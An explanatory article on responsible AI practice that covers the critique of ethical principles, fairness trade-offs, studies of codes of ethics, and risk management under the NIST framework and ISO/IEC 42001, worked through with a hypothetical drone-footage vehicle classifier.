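# Responsible AI practice: risk management, compliance and assurance beyond ethical principles

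## What responsible AI means

Responsible AI is the attempt to put ethical principles for artificial intelligence into practice. Organisations that build, buy or use AI systems take general statements, such as "our AI will be fair", and try to turn them into procedures that staff must follow and outsiders can check. These include risk management, legal compliance, testing, audit and conditions of purchase. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, similarly defines responsible AI as a set of "practices and governance mechanisms" meant to make systems safe, fair and beneficial and ensure they perform as intended.

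In this field, an ethical principle is a general statement of what AI should be, such as fair, reliable or accountable, with no test attached. The UK government has five. One, as worded in its *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), is that "AI systems should be appropriately transparent and explainable." This gives developers a rough aim but no way to tell whether a product has met it, because the principle doesn't specify how much transparency or explainability is appropriate.

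### The wave of principles

Most of the early sets of AI ethical principles appeared between about 2016 and 2019. Google and the German software company SAP both published theirs in 2018. Jessica Fjeld, who led a comparison of thirty-six such documents at Harvard, recalled in the Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020) that in early 2018 she seemed to hear of a new set "every other day". She could see that the vocabulary recurred but not how similar the documents were.

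The best-known account of what responsible AI means comes from Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) at ETH Zurich. They found 84 documents that set out principles or guidelines for ethical AI, 88% of them released after 2016. Private companies issued 19 and government agencies 18. The rest came from universities, professional societies, non-profit groups, international bodies, a federation of trade unions and a political party. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for more than a third of the documents, and none came from an individual African or South American country.

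The researchers then coded the text of each document and grouped the results under eleven principles. Transparency came up in 73 of the 84 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (the avoidance of harm) in 60, responsibility in 60 and privacy in 47. The field is usually said to have converged on these five principles, though none of them appears in every document.

The issuers share much of their vocabulary, but Jobin and colleagues found wide differences in substance. Issuers who wanted transparency disagreed about what a developer should disclose: the source code, the use of data, the system's limitations, or even who had invested in it. Issuers who wanted responsibility seldom defined it, and they variously assigned it to developers, designers, "institutions" or the whole industry. Some of the recommended measures are also in tension. For instance, larger and more diverse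 datasets may reduce bias, but they are hard to reconcile with giving individuals more control over their data.

A second count from the same year, by contrast, found "remarkably limited consensus". In *Principles and Business Processes for Responsible AI*, the Australian consultant Clarke (2019) broke the contents of 30 documents, eight of them about information technology in general, into 50 fairly specific instructions, such as to conduct an impact assessment or ensure that effective remedies exist. The average document contained only 10 of the 50, even though he gave credit for partial matches. Only 11 of the 30 asked for an impact assessment.

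Both results can be true. Some of the difference comes from the method, since sorting texts under 50 headings will show less overlap than sorting them under eleven. The Zurich team's heading of justice and fairness covered any document that mentioned non-discrimination, accessibility, diversity or the right to redress. But some of the difference is substantive, because the issuers agreed much more on what to call the goals than on what anyone should do about them.

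Reviews of AI ethics documents also differ in how many shared principles they find. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) lists several reviews, of which one found convergence on three principles, another on five and another on ten. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023), a later and larger review, covered 200 documents from 37 countries and identified at least 17 recurring principles. Any list of AI ethics principles therefore reflects how its compilers grouped them. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) reports little evidence that the documents changed what developers build.

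### A loosely used term

Most technology companies began serious work on responsible AI in 2018, at about the height of this wave, according to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026). The paper reviews 161 empirical studies of people who do this work, and it describes responsible AI more as a matter of everyday decisions, trade-offs and workflows than of abstract principles. The work has since become common. According to Stanford HAI, the share of businesses with no responsible AI policy fell from 24% to 11% in 2025. But adopting a policy is only a small step, and Deng and colleagues found that practitioners often still lack the training and organisational support to carry the work out.

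"Responsible AI" has no settled meaning. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a literature review, found that writers often use it interchangeably with "ethical AI" and "trustworthy AI". Clarke thought ethical analysis offered organisations very little, and used "responsible AI" to mean risk assessment and risk management that cover the people a system affects as well as the organisation that runs it. Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks*, apply the label to laws, technical standards and companies' published principles. *A Responsible Artificial Intelligence Framework for Groundwater Modeling* (2026) repeats a narrower, earlier definition, which requires a responsible AI system to ensure auditability and accountability according to specifications and the regulation of the field that uses it. The US Department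 of Defense has its own definition. The glossary of the OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) explains "AI system", "due diligence" and "stakeholders" but has no entry for "responsible AI".

What most of these uses have in common is a concern with practice, with what somebody does and how somebody else could check it. That is enough to separate responsible AI from three neighbouring terms:

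- **AI ethics** is the study of what is right and wrong in the making and use of AI, and of the reasons why.
- **AI safety** is the scientific and technical effort to keep AI systems from causing harm, whether through error, misuse or a loss of human control.
- **AI governance**, in the UK government's usage, is the whole range of laws, regulations, policies, institutions and norms through which people make decisions about AI.

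The borders are not sharp. An engineer who tests a system for dangerous errors may be doing AI safety and responsible AI at once.

### From principle to judgement

The UK government distinguishes the "what" of AI policy, which principles supply, from the "how", which it expects technical standards and assurance to supply. Assurance means giving others justified confidence in a claim about a system.

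In a hypothetical example, a defence ministry buys software that marks vehicles in drone footage as military or civilian, for a human analyst to check. The ministry has also published a set of ethical principles, one of which is that its AI will be reliable. Getting from that principle to a defensible decision to use the software takes six linked steps.

| Link | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
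| Principle | A general statement of what AI should be, with no test attached | The ministry's AI will be reliable |
| Requirement | A statement specific enough for someone to show that a system meets it or fails it | In stated conditions, the software marks fewer than 1% of civilian vehicles as military, shown with 95% confidence |
| Control | A measure that lowers a risk, such as a human check, a technical limit or an approval step | An analyst checks the marks before anyone acts on them |
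| Test | A procedure that compares what the system does with what the requirement demands | Testers run the software on footage of vehicles whose true type they know, and count the errors |
| Evidence | The record from which other people can check the result | The footage, the counts, the conditions and the version of the software |
| Judgement | A decision to accept or refuse the system, by a named person who must answer for it | An official approves the software for the stated conditions, restricts its use or turns it down |

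Getting from "reliable" to the requirement takes the most thought, because the ministry has to make several choices that the word does not determine.

A requirement has to specify which failure it covers. The software can mark a civilian vehicle as military, which could contribute to an attack on civilians, or mark a military vehicle as civilian, which could leave the ministry's own soldiers exposed. The 1% requirement covers only the first error. The second needs its own requirement, and meeting one makes the other harder to meet, since software that needs stronger evidence to mark a vehicle as military will generally miss more military vehicles.

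The requirement also has to specify what the percentage is a percentage of. If it were 90% accuracy across all vehicles, and 90% of the vehicles in the test footage were military, software that marked every vehicle as military would pass despite getting every civilian vehicle wrong. Counting errors as a share of civilian vehicles prevents this.

The conditions matter because image recognition that works in one setting can fail in another. For drone footage, they would include the camera, the aircraft's height, the light, the weather and the terrain. The requirement does not cover performance outside those conditions.

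The confidence figure is needed because a test covers only a sample of cases. Suppose testers show the software 100 civilian vehicles and it marks none of them as military. Software with a true error rate of exactly 1% would still get all 100 right about 37% of the time (0.99^100), assuming the vehicles are independent of one another, so this result is only weak evidence that the true rate is below 1%. Requiring 95% confidence means setting a harder test, which software with a true error rate of 1% or more would pass at most 5% of the time.

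Someone at the ministry has to choose the 1% threshold, because neither ethics nor statistics supplies it. They should do so knowing that it still allows some civilian vehicles to be marked wrongly. They should also choose it before the test, since a threshold picked after seeing the results only describes those results. Stanford HAI follows the same order in its illustration of reliability, in which a team sets accuracy and failure thresholds before launch, validates the system against them and keeps monitoring it in use.

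Statements this precise can become outdated. Allison-Hope and colleagues suspect that high-level processes, such as a general duty to assess and reduce risks, last longer than detailed requirements. They cite the EU's AI Act, which legislators drafted before generative AI became prominent and whose more specific rules may not suit later developments. Similarly, if the ministry fits a new camera to its drones, the old test no longer covers the stated conditions. The change doesn't affect the principle that the ministry's AI will be reliable, but that principle remains uninformative.

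The analyst's check is a control that the test in the table does not examine. The software could meet its requirement while tired analysts approve every mark without looking, or fall slightly short of it while careful analysts catch nearly every error. Either way, some risk will remain after the controls, and the official at the end of the chain accepts or refuses this residual risk. A test result can inform that decision but does not determine it. For example, the official might reject software that passed because the next operation will take place in terrain that the test left out. The decision is a judgement by someone answerable because other people know who made it and can demand the reasons. Similarly, in Stanford HAI's example of accountability, a company names an owner for a high-risk system and writes down who may approve its release.

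*Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026), which draws on interviews with 14 people who design or govern AI systems for use against human trafficking, argues that people work out what their principles mean as they run into particular data, users and problems. On this view, the chain in the table does not run only from values to engineering. The paper also argues that choices that seem technical, such as which categories to use and what to treat as the true answer, are already ethical ones. For example, developers in that field have used certain features of escort advertisements as signs of trafficking, although the same features occur in advertisements for consensual sex work. Fourteen interviews in one unusual field cannot show how common this is elsewhere, but the point about categories also applies to the ministry's software. Before testers can count errors, somebody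 has to label the vehicles in the test footage and decide how to classify a pickup truck that sometimes carries fighters and sometimes vegetables. If the labellers class every pickup near the front line as military, the software can meet the 1% requirement while marking farmers' trucks as military, because the test will not count those as errors.

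## Why principles alone are considered insufficient

The standard argument against relying on principles comes from *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), by Mittelstadt, a data ethicist at the Oxford Internet Institute. By then, several reviewers had noticed that AI ethics documents were converging on something close to the four principles of medical ethics: respect for patients' autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. The resemblance looked encouraging because doctors and hospitals do use those principles.

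Mittelstadt thinks the comparison with medicine is misleading. He argues that principles work in medicine because doctors have common aims and duties to the patient, a long professional history with settled norms, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability. AI development lacked all four, so he doubted that principles would work as well there. This argument from analogy shows that AI developers lacked conditions that helped doctors, but not that principles need those conditions to work.

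### The comparison with medicine

Doctors and patients can disagree about treatment, but both want the patient to get better. Law and professional codes build on this by giving doctors a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient, because private companies owe their main fiduciary duty to shareholders and the people their systems affect are often not their customers. In the hypothetical defence ministry example, the software's supplier answers to the ministry, while a farmer whose truck the software marks as military has no relationship with either.

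Hospitals also face financial pressure, and private companies develop many new treatments, but Mittelstadt argues that strict regulation stops them from sacrificing patients to profit. That seems right, but it means that much of the protection he credits to common aims comes from the law. He also allows that developers of public-sector systems may have an implicit commitment to the public. This commitment would help protect the ministry's own citizens, though perhaps less so civilians in another country.

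There is little evidence that aims have converged since 2019. Many programmers now write configuration files with instructions for how AI coding agents should behave in a project. Gao (2026), in *Ethics by Configuration*, used a language model to classify 40,079 of these files and found ethics-related statements in 39.4% of them. In a closer reading of 702 samples, the statements mainly concerned developers, maintainers and other members of the project's community, whereas public ethics frameworks are meant to protect society and end users. Some of this focus is natural in files about the development process, but it is consistent with Mittelstadt's claim that nobody involved in development represents the people affected.

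The medical profession has also debated for centuries what makes a good doctor, and it learned a lot from its worst failures. Nazi experiments on prisoners led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947. The Tuskegee study, in which US researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated, helped bring about a federal law on research in 1974 and the Belmont Report on research ethics in 1978. AI developers have no comparable history. They come from many disciplines, work in large teams and may never see the effects of their decisions. The codes of the two largest professional associations, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), are short and offer little specific advice.

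This premise has barely weakened. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) still treats it as an open question whether people in the software industry have adopted the ACM and IEEE codes. But professional norms have limits even in medicine. The Hippocratic tradition was already ancient by the time of the Tuskegee syphilis study and did not prevent it.

The premise about methods needs qualifying. Doctors seldom reason directly from "avoid harm" to a treatment, because hospital policies, ethics committees and earlier cases have already established most of what the principle requires in practice. AI developers also had methods in 2019, such as value-sensitive design, which brings the values of affected people into the design process. But researchers had tried these methods mostly in universities, and they helped people discuss values without showing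 how far the finished product reflected them.

Mittelstadt adds that agreement on a principle does not justify the requirements people derive from it. Each step from principle to requirement needs its own reasons, as the ministry's choice of a 1% limit did.

There are many more methods now. Allison-Hope and colleagues list frameworks from governments, international bodies, industry groups and individual companies, including the AI Risk Management Framework that the US standards agency NIST published in 2023. *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence* (Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo, 2024) describes a similar shift among defence organisations, from the "what" of AI ethics to the "how". Even the configuration files in Gao's sample express ethics as concrete rules for the agent. But there is still little proof that the methods work. *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice* (Vakkuri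 and Kemell, 2019) reports one encouraging early result: developers who used RESOLVEDD, a decision method from business ethics, considered ethics more and showed more responsibility, even though they were required to use it.

Mittelstadt's argument has dated most on accountability. A negligent doctor can be sued and lose their licence, but in 2019 AI developers faced little of this outside areas such as data protection. The ACM or IEEE could expel a member, but that person could keep working as before. Mittelstadt thought stronger mechanisms were unlikely in the near term, but five years later the EU adopted its AI Act, and other binding laws now cover some developers. His view of the profession was more accurate. He proposed licensing the developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police, but in most countries AI developers still don't need a licence.

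The law has partly caught up, methods exist but with little proof that they work, and the gap in aims and professional norms is still wide. The argument is weaker than it was in 2019, but largely because governments and organisations have supplemented the principles, as Mittelstadt recommended.

### When principles conflict

Even if AI developers had everything that doctors have, their principles could still conflict, and lists of principles usually include no rule for deciding which should give way. Petersen (2021), in *Ethical guidelines for the use of artificial intelligence and value conflict challenges*, asks what decision-makers should do when accuracy, privacy, non-discrimination and transparency clash, using criminal sentencing as an example. The most accurate model might be one that nobody can explain to the defendant. Mittelstadt points out that there is no universally accepted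 ranking of principles to settle such cases.

A single principle can also conflict with itself. Suppose a court uses software to flag defendants who are likely to reoffend, and that people in group A reoffend more often than people in group B. These are two reasonable definitions of fairness:

- **Equal error rates.** The software catches the same share of reoffenders in each group and wrongly flags the same share of everyone else.
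- **Equal meaning of a flag.** The same share of flagged people go on to reoffend in each group.

In this invented case, the software has equal error rates across groups. In every group, it correctly flags 80% of the people who reoffend and wrongly flags 20% of those who don't.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
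| Reoffenders flagged (80%) | 400 | 160 |
| Others flagged wrongly (20%) | 100 | 160 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 400 of 500, or 80% | 160 of 320, or 50% |

Flags are right four times out of five for people in group A but only half the time for people in group B, so a judge who treats all flags alike will be too harsh on group B.

Suppose the developers fix this by making flags 80% correct in both groups while still catching 80% of reoffenders. The software then wrongly flags 40 people in group B, or 5% of the 800 who do not reoffend, but still wrongly flags 20% of those who do not reoffend in group A. Someone who does not reoffend is now four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. If the developers also lower group A's rate of wrongful flags to 5% and keep flags 80% correct, the software can catch only 100 of that group's 500 reoffenders, or 20%, compared with 80%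 in group B.

Better engineering can shrink these gaps, but it can't remove them unless the software makes no mistakes. Let b be the share of a group that reoffends, c the share of reoffenders the software catches, w the share of others it flags wrongly, and s the share of flags that are correct. Correct flags make up cb of the group and wrong flags make up w(1 − b), so:

s = cb / (cb + w(1 − b))

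Rearranging gives:

w = c × b/(1 − b) × (1 − s)/s

When software flags people it predicts have some property, and that property is more common in one group than in another, the groups cannot be treated equally on every measure. If the share of flags that are correct is the same in both groups, and so is the share of people with the property who are flagged, then the share of people without the property who are wrongly flagged must differ, unless the software flags nobody wrongly or catches nobody. *In defense of ethical guidelines* (Lundgren, 2023) describes the same kind of conflict: when groups differ in how common a property is and nobody can predict it perfectly, some sensible measures of fairness cannot all be met at once.

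Someone therefore has to choose which measure of fairness to prioritise. Defendants may care most about their chance of being wrongly flagged, while judges need to know how often flags are correct. A court that adopted the principle "Our AI will be fair" would still have to make this choice, because the principle is compatible with either option.

### Agreement on words

In the court example, everyone could understand both definitions and still face the conflict. People can also endorse the same sentence because each of them reads it differently. Mittelstadt calls fairness and dignity "essentially contested concepts", a philosopher's term for ideas whose meaning depends on people's wider moral and political beliefs. Two people can hold different interpretations sincerely and reasonably, and not discover the disagreement until they try to write a requirement, when they may already have announced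 a consensus.

Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, worries that companies can choose whichever definition of a term like sustainability fits a product they have already designed. Many AI principles include sustainability, and the oil and gas industry promotes its own use of AI as sustainable.

Lundgren accepts that the words are vague but thinks this is sometimes useful. If no system can satisfy every definition of fairness, a general principle can name the value at stake, and more detailed guidelines can require developers to choose a definition, apply it and disclose their choice. He cites guidelines that do this for the trade-off between explainability and performance. They suggest that accuracy may matter more in healthcare, while explainability is crucial in policing.

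This is a good answer where such a requirement exists, because people can then see the disagreement and contest it. It does not apply to documents that offer only the general term, as many of those published from 2016 to 2019 did.

### Ethics washing

Other critics suspect that companies use ethical principles to look responsible and to put off binding law. They call this "ethics washing", after "greenwashing", the practice of making a business look more environmentally friendly than it is.

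Mittelstadt argues that developers give up nothing by signing up to a code without enforceable obligations, but doing so can immediately improve their reputation. It also gives policymakers a reason not to regulate. Munn gives the example of an advisory council that Google announced in 2019 to review its work against its AI principles. The council would have had no power to veto a project.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the expert group that wrote the European Commission's ethics guidelines, complained that industry "organizes and cultivates ethical debates to buy time". Haggstrom (2019), who had worked with him on proposed text for the guidelines, endorsed this complaint the day after their release.

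This is testimony about motives from people who were disappointed with the result, and it is hard to check, because a company that wanted to delay regulation might publish the same principles as one that sincerely wanted to behave well. The EU did later legislate, and the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Examples of international principles* notes that the AI Act refers to the European Commission's ethics guidelines. The principles therefore did not prevent a law and probably helped to shape one. They may still have delayed or softened it, but nobody can know what law Europe would have passed without them.

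For a buyer such as the ministry, a supplier's motives matter less than whether its statement commits it to anything. Mittelstadt offers questions that help to judge this, including how outsiders will know that an organisation is following its principles and what happens if it fails to.

### What reading a code changes

Whether principles affect behaviour is partly an empirical question. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the ACM's code, which the association intends as a basis for ethical decisions, with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience.

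Each participant imagined that they had just joined a company as a lead developer. The researchers told a randomly chosen group of 34 students and 56 professionals that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the other 29 students and 49 professionals that the backbone was the ACM code, showed them a short version of it and linked to the full text. Everyone then said what they would do in 11 situations, most adapted from developers' posts on an online forum or from an earlier study of corporate codes. For each situation, they could pick one of two actions or say they were unsure. In one, the two actions were downloading data to a personal hard drive to carry on working at home and staying late at the office.

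The researchers found no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, among either students or professionals. They also tracked the students' visits to the page with the code, and excluding the two students who had barely looked at it did not change the result.

Critics of AI ethics have often overstated what this experiment showed. It measured what people said they would do after one brief exposure to a code, in situations with only two options, and did not observe anyone working. Yet *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) took it to show that the effectiveness of codes is "almost zero", and Munn wrote that developers did not alter their established ways of working.

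The groups were also small. With 49 and 56 professionals, a standard comparison of two percentages has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if it is at least about 27 percentage points, and correcting for the 11 situations tested raises that threshold. In the situation about collecting user data, 59% of professionals who saw the code chose the second option, compared with 46% of those who did not; among students, the figures were 52% and 35%. Chance could easily produce one gap like this among 11 situations, but the study was too small to rule out a real effect of that size.

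Another limitation is that the comparison group also heard that their new company had strong ethical standards. The study therefore tested whether a detailed code adds anything to a general appeal to ethics, not whether a code works better than no mention of ethics. In some situations, the code also had little room to help. For example, 32 of the 34 students who never saw it chose to stay late rather than take the data home.

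An unplanned finding may be more useful. One situation resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers wrote software that cheated pollution tests. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had said they would write the cheating software, and students who did not mention it were more willing to write it (p = 0.013). This suggests that a memorable case could influence decisions more than a list of principles, but the researchers did not assign knowledge of the scandal at random, so students who follow such news may differ from the rest in other ways.

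A newer trial had the same main result. Kluge Corrêa, William Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Codes of ethics in IT*, gave some of 225 IT students and professionals a multimedia version of the ACM code and found no measurable effect on how they answered ethical dilemmas. This second null result strengthens the evidence, though both trials tested passive exposure and measured survey answers.

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, used a task closer to real work. They had about 400 machine learning engineers write software that predicts people's mathematical ability from details in a job application, then checked its predictions for 20,000 people whose test scores they knew. One group received representative training data, and the others received data with realistic gaps in the kinds of people it covered. Some of these engineers with incomplete data also got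 a reminder that algorithms can be biased, either alone or with a plain-language guide to correcting the problem.

Better data reduced bias the most. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. The guide helped the engineers who understood it, but most did not follow its advice, and their software was worse than that of engineers who received only the reminder. General awareness therefore had some effect on the work, but not on bias, which was the subject of the reminder.

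More active measures look somewhat better. *Effective, but not all the time* (2021), an experiment on corporate codes, found that a code works better when people sign it, while its tone makes no difference. In *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), people who discussed technology design in groups that included AI agents scored more than one standard deviation higher afterwards on awareness of ethical issues and reasoning about consequences. However, a before-and-after test of awareness is weak evidence of what people will do under a deadline.

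Mittelstadt cites a review of research on professional codes, which found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only when organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) similarly found that AI developers regarded ethics as important in principle but remote from their work, and that they took ethical issues into account when regulation forced them to.

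### Insufficient or useless

Principles can be insufficient on their own and still be useful alongside methods, laws and people to enforce them. The experiments with the ACM code tested it without any of that support, so they are almost entirely evidence about whether principles are sufficient on their own.

Munn argues that AI principles are useless. He calls them meaningless because their terms are contested, isolated because the technology industry and its training largely ignore ethics, and toothless because nothing happens to those who break them. He also calls them a dangerous distraction, since the time and money spent on them could go to better things, such as auditing or work on wider injustice.

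Lundgren's paper is a direct reply to Munn. He agrees that general principles alone give too little guidance, but says that Munn picked out the weak documents. The guidelines Lundgren prefers break seven principles down into more than 70 requirements. He also thinks Munn expects too much of guidelines in translating principles into practice. In his view, a guideline only has to let a non-expert tell whether a developer has met it, and does not have to supply the engineering solution.

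That is the right test, but some of Lundgren's own examples do not clearly pass it. One is that developers should communicate a system's limitations in a "clear, understandable, and proactive manner". He considers this clear enough for a reasonable person to judge, yet two reasonable people could easily disagree about whether a user manual meets it. Another is that organisations should establish a culture that "strongly promotes ethical behavior", which is closer to a principle than a requirement.

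Lundgren concedes that guidelines alone lack enforcement and says that it has to come from elsewhere. For example, a company could make a legally binding promise to follow a guideline, or guidelines could feed into technical standards and then into law. He compares this with the CE mark, by which manufacturers themselves declare that a product meets European rules. The comparison supports voluntary ethics less than he suggests, because the law requires the mark on the products it covers and authorities can act against false declarations.

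He also notes that many guidelines already include Munn's alternatives, such as transparency and auditing. The proposals are therefore not new, but their presence in guidelines does not show that anyone carries them out, which was Munn's complaint. Munn, however, gives no estimate of how much principles cost or how the money would otherwise have been spent, so his claim that principles crowd out better work is a conjecture.

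The route from guidelines to law is the best evidence that principles are not useless. Mittelstadt himself wrote that the principled approach could be called a success if AI ethics led to a unified regulatory framework with clear duties to users. The AI Act does not go as far as the fiduciary duties he had in mind, but its link to the Commission's guidelines suggests that principles can contribute to law as well as substitute for it.

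Elizabeth Seger defends principles for their effect on professional culture, which she thinks critics overlook. She accepts that principles are hard to translate into rules and that companies can abuse them, and she wants external regulation too. In medicine, the principle of respect for patients' autonomy helped to change the assumption that the doctor knows best. Doctors who have absorbed that principle will make sure a patient understands an operation before agreeing to it, whereas others may just collect the signature that the rules require. In Seger's view, shared values guide people where no rule applies and make them more willing to follow the rules in good faith.

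None of the experiments tests this, because they used questionnaires, which are too short to observe a culture forming. The medical example is suggestive, but new laws and review committees came at the same time as the new principles, so their separate effects are hard to measure. Mittelstadt's point about professional history also applies, because social pressure works best in a community whose members care what the others think, and AI developers may not be such a community.

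Still, the ministry will depend on something like what Seger describes. It can record that an analyst checked each mark, but writing a rule that makes the analyst look properly at the four-hundredth truck will be much harder.

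## How risk management works

A ministry can foresee that its analyst may stop looking properly at the trucks, and it can act before anyone gets hurt. Risk management is the routine for doing so. An organisation lists what could go wrong, judges how likely and how bad each harm would be, takes measures against the worst ones and decides whether it can accept the remaining risk. Engineers and insurers used this method long before anyone applied it to AI.

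In risk management, a risk is a possible harm described by how likely and how severe it is. The *AI Risk Management Framework* (AI RMF 1.0) from NIST, the US standards agency, uses nearly the same definition, combining an event's probability with the magnitude of its consequences. Describing risks this way at least makes it possible to rank them, whereas a principle such as "reliable" gives no order of priority.

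### The cycle

Guides divide the work differently, but most of them cover the same six steps.

The ministry first establishes the context, which covers what the software is for, who will use it, where, and which laws apply. It also sets its risk tolerance, which is how much risk it is ready to bear to achieve its aims. Like the 1% threshold, this should be set before the test results arrive. The ministry should also ask at this stage whether it needs AI at all. To answer that, it needs to find out how often analysts working without the software mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one. NIST warns that such human baselines are hard to establish because AI systems and people perform tasks differently.

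Next, it identifies the possible harms and who would bear them. Civilians and soldiers are obviously at risk, but the analyst may also be blamed for a mistake that the software made more likely. The list should also include foreseeable misuse, such as a commander who is short of analysts and starts counting enemy vehicles from unchecked marks. Clarke calls people "usees" if a system affects them but they never use it. The farmer with the truck is one, and nobody at the ministry is likely to speak for him.

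The ministry then estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, using tests, incident reports and experience with similar systems. The simplest method is to multiply the two estimates. A 10% chance of harming 20 people and a 1% chance of harming 200 both come to an expected two people harmed. Many organisations would still treat the larger disaster as worse because it is harder to recover from, so the product is only a starting point for ranking the harms.

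The fourth step is choosing controls. NIST lists four possible responses to a risk: mitigate it, transfer it, avoid it or accept it. The ministry could mitigate the risk of wrong marks by having an analyst check them, or avoid much of it by not using the software over towns. Transfer usually means insurance or a contract that makes the supplier pay, which shifts the financial cost of an accident but does not protect the farmer from being killed.

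Some risk remains after these steps, and a named person has to accept or refuse it. NIST advises against trying to eliminate risk, since nobody can prevent every failure and the attempt can waste resources needed for other risks. But when the risk is unacceptable, for instance because severe harm is already occurring, it tells organisations to stop development and deployment until they can manage it.

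Finally, the ministry monitors the software in use, because the earlier answers go out of date. The supplier may change the model, the enemy may start moving supplies in farm trucks, or the analysts may get used to the system. If a change is large enough, the ministry returns to the first step. Somebody also needs the authority and the means to switch the software off.

### A worked example

In a month, the software classifies 10,000 civilian vehicles and 200 military ones. It wrongly marks 1% of the civilian vehicles as military, which is the limit the ministry set, and correctly marks 90% of the military ones. It therefore marks 100 civilian and 180 military vehicles as military, so about 36% of the vehicles marked as military are civilian.

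The wrongly marked vehicles make up 1% of civilian vehicles but 36% of all marked vehicles. These percentages differ so much because civilian vehicles outnumber military ones by fifty to one, so even a small error rate among them produces a lot of errors. If the two kinds of vehicle were equally common, only about 1% of the software's marks would be wrong. Statisticians call the share of vehicles that are military the base rate, and here it is about 2%, or 200 in 10,200. The court's flags in the earlier example were less reliable for group B for the same reason.

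The software is nevertheless right about 10,080 of the 10,200 vehicles, or 98.8%. A supplier could truthfully advertise that figure, and an analyst who had read it would have some reason to believe whatever appeared on the screen, even though more than one mark in three is wrong.

Automation bias, or over-trust, is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. NIST cautions that people may assume AI systems work well in all settings and often see them as more objective than humans, whether or not this is correct. Suppose an attentive analyst catches 90% of the wrong marks, and over-trust lowers this to 50%. For simplicity, suppose also that the analyst never rejects a correct mark.

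| In one month | Attentive analyst | Over-trusting analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong marks from the software | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong marks the analyst catches | 90 | 50 |
| Wrong marks that pass | 10 | 50 |
| Correct marks that pass | 180 | 180 |
| Share of passed marks that are wrong | 5% | 22% |

Five times as many civilian vehicles get through in the right-hand column, with the same software and the same test results. The ministry's requirement does not register the difference, because it covers only the software. The number of wrong marks that pass is:

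civilian vehicles × software's error rate × share of errors the analyst misses

With an attentive analyst, this is 10,000 × 1% × 10% = 10, and with an over-trusting one it is 10,000 × 1% × 50% = 50. To get back to 10 without changing the analyst's behaviour, the ministry would need software that wrongly marks only 0.2% of civilian vehicles, a fifth of the current limit.

The ministry could instead write a requirement for the software and the analyst together, such as that no more than 10 in every 10,000 civilian vehicles are still marked as military after the analyst's review. This is closer to the harm the ministry cares about, but it is more expensive to test because it requires real analysts working under realistic pressure. Even this requirement limits only the rate of wrong marks, so if the ministry doubles its drone flights over the same sort of terrain, twice as many will pass.

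The arithmetic also changes which controls look worthwhile. If a second over-trusting analyst were added and each independently caught half of the errors, 25 would pass instead of 50. The real number would probably lie between 25 and 50, because the same blurry pickup is likely to fool both analysts and the second may defer to the first.

Reducing the over-trust itself may work better. The ministry could mix the marked vehicles with unmarked ones and hide the software's answer until the analyst has given their own. At 280 marks a month, or about nine a day, the analyst has time for this unless the marks arrive in bursts during an operation. The ministry could also add footage of known civilian vehicles, falsely marked as military, to the queue and count how many the analyst catches. Without a measurement like this, the official who accepts the residual risk does not know whether it is nearer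 10 or 50.

None of these controls helps much with the 20 military vehicles that the software missed, because an analyst who checks only the marks will never see them. How severe either error is depends on what happens after the analyst's review. Ten wrong marks are much less dangerous if a commander needs a second source before ordering a strike than if the marks go straight into a target list.

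### The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001

Two documents have done the most to make this cycle routine for AI. One is the US framework, which NIST released in January 2023 for voluntary use. NIST's main page for it, *AI Risk Management Framework*, gives its current status. The other is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published the same year. National bodies republish its text as their own standards. For example, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) is identical to the original.

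NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central chapter of the US framework, groups 72 outcomes into four functions. Map covers context and possible harms, Measure covers testing and tracking, and Manage covers the response. Govern applies across the other three. It includes policies, training, an inventory of the organisation's AI systems and a clear division of responsibilities, with senior executives answerable for decisions about risk. In the ministry, Govern would determine who may approve the software and whether that person has the right to reject it.

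ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for a management system, meaning the policies, roles and processes through which an organisation pursues its objectives. It applies to the organisation more than to any one product, and much of it sets out what the organisation "shall" do. An annex lists 38 reference controls, such as keeping event logs while a system is in use and giving staff a way to report concerns. An organisation doesn't have to adopt all 38, but it must produce a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls it considers necessary and gives its reasons for including or excluding controls. Outside bodies can certify an organisation against the standard.

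| Step | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Set the context | Document purposes, users, laws and risk tolerance (Map) | Determine roles, legal context and criteria for acceptable risk |
| Identify harms and who bears them | Describe impacts on people, groups and society (Map) | Assess impacts on individuals, groups and societies |
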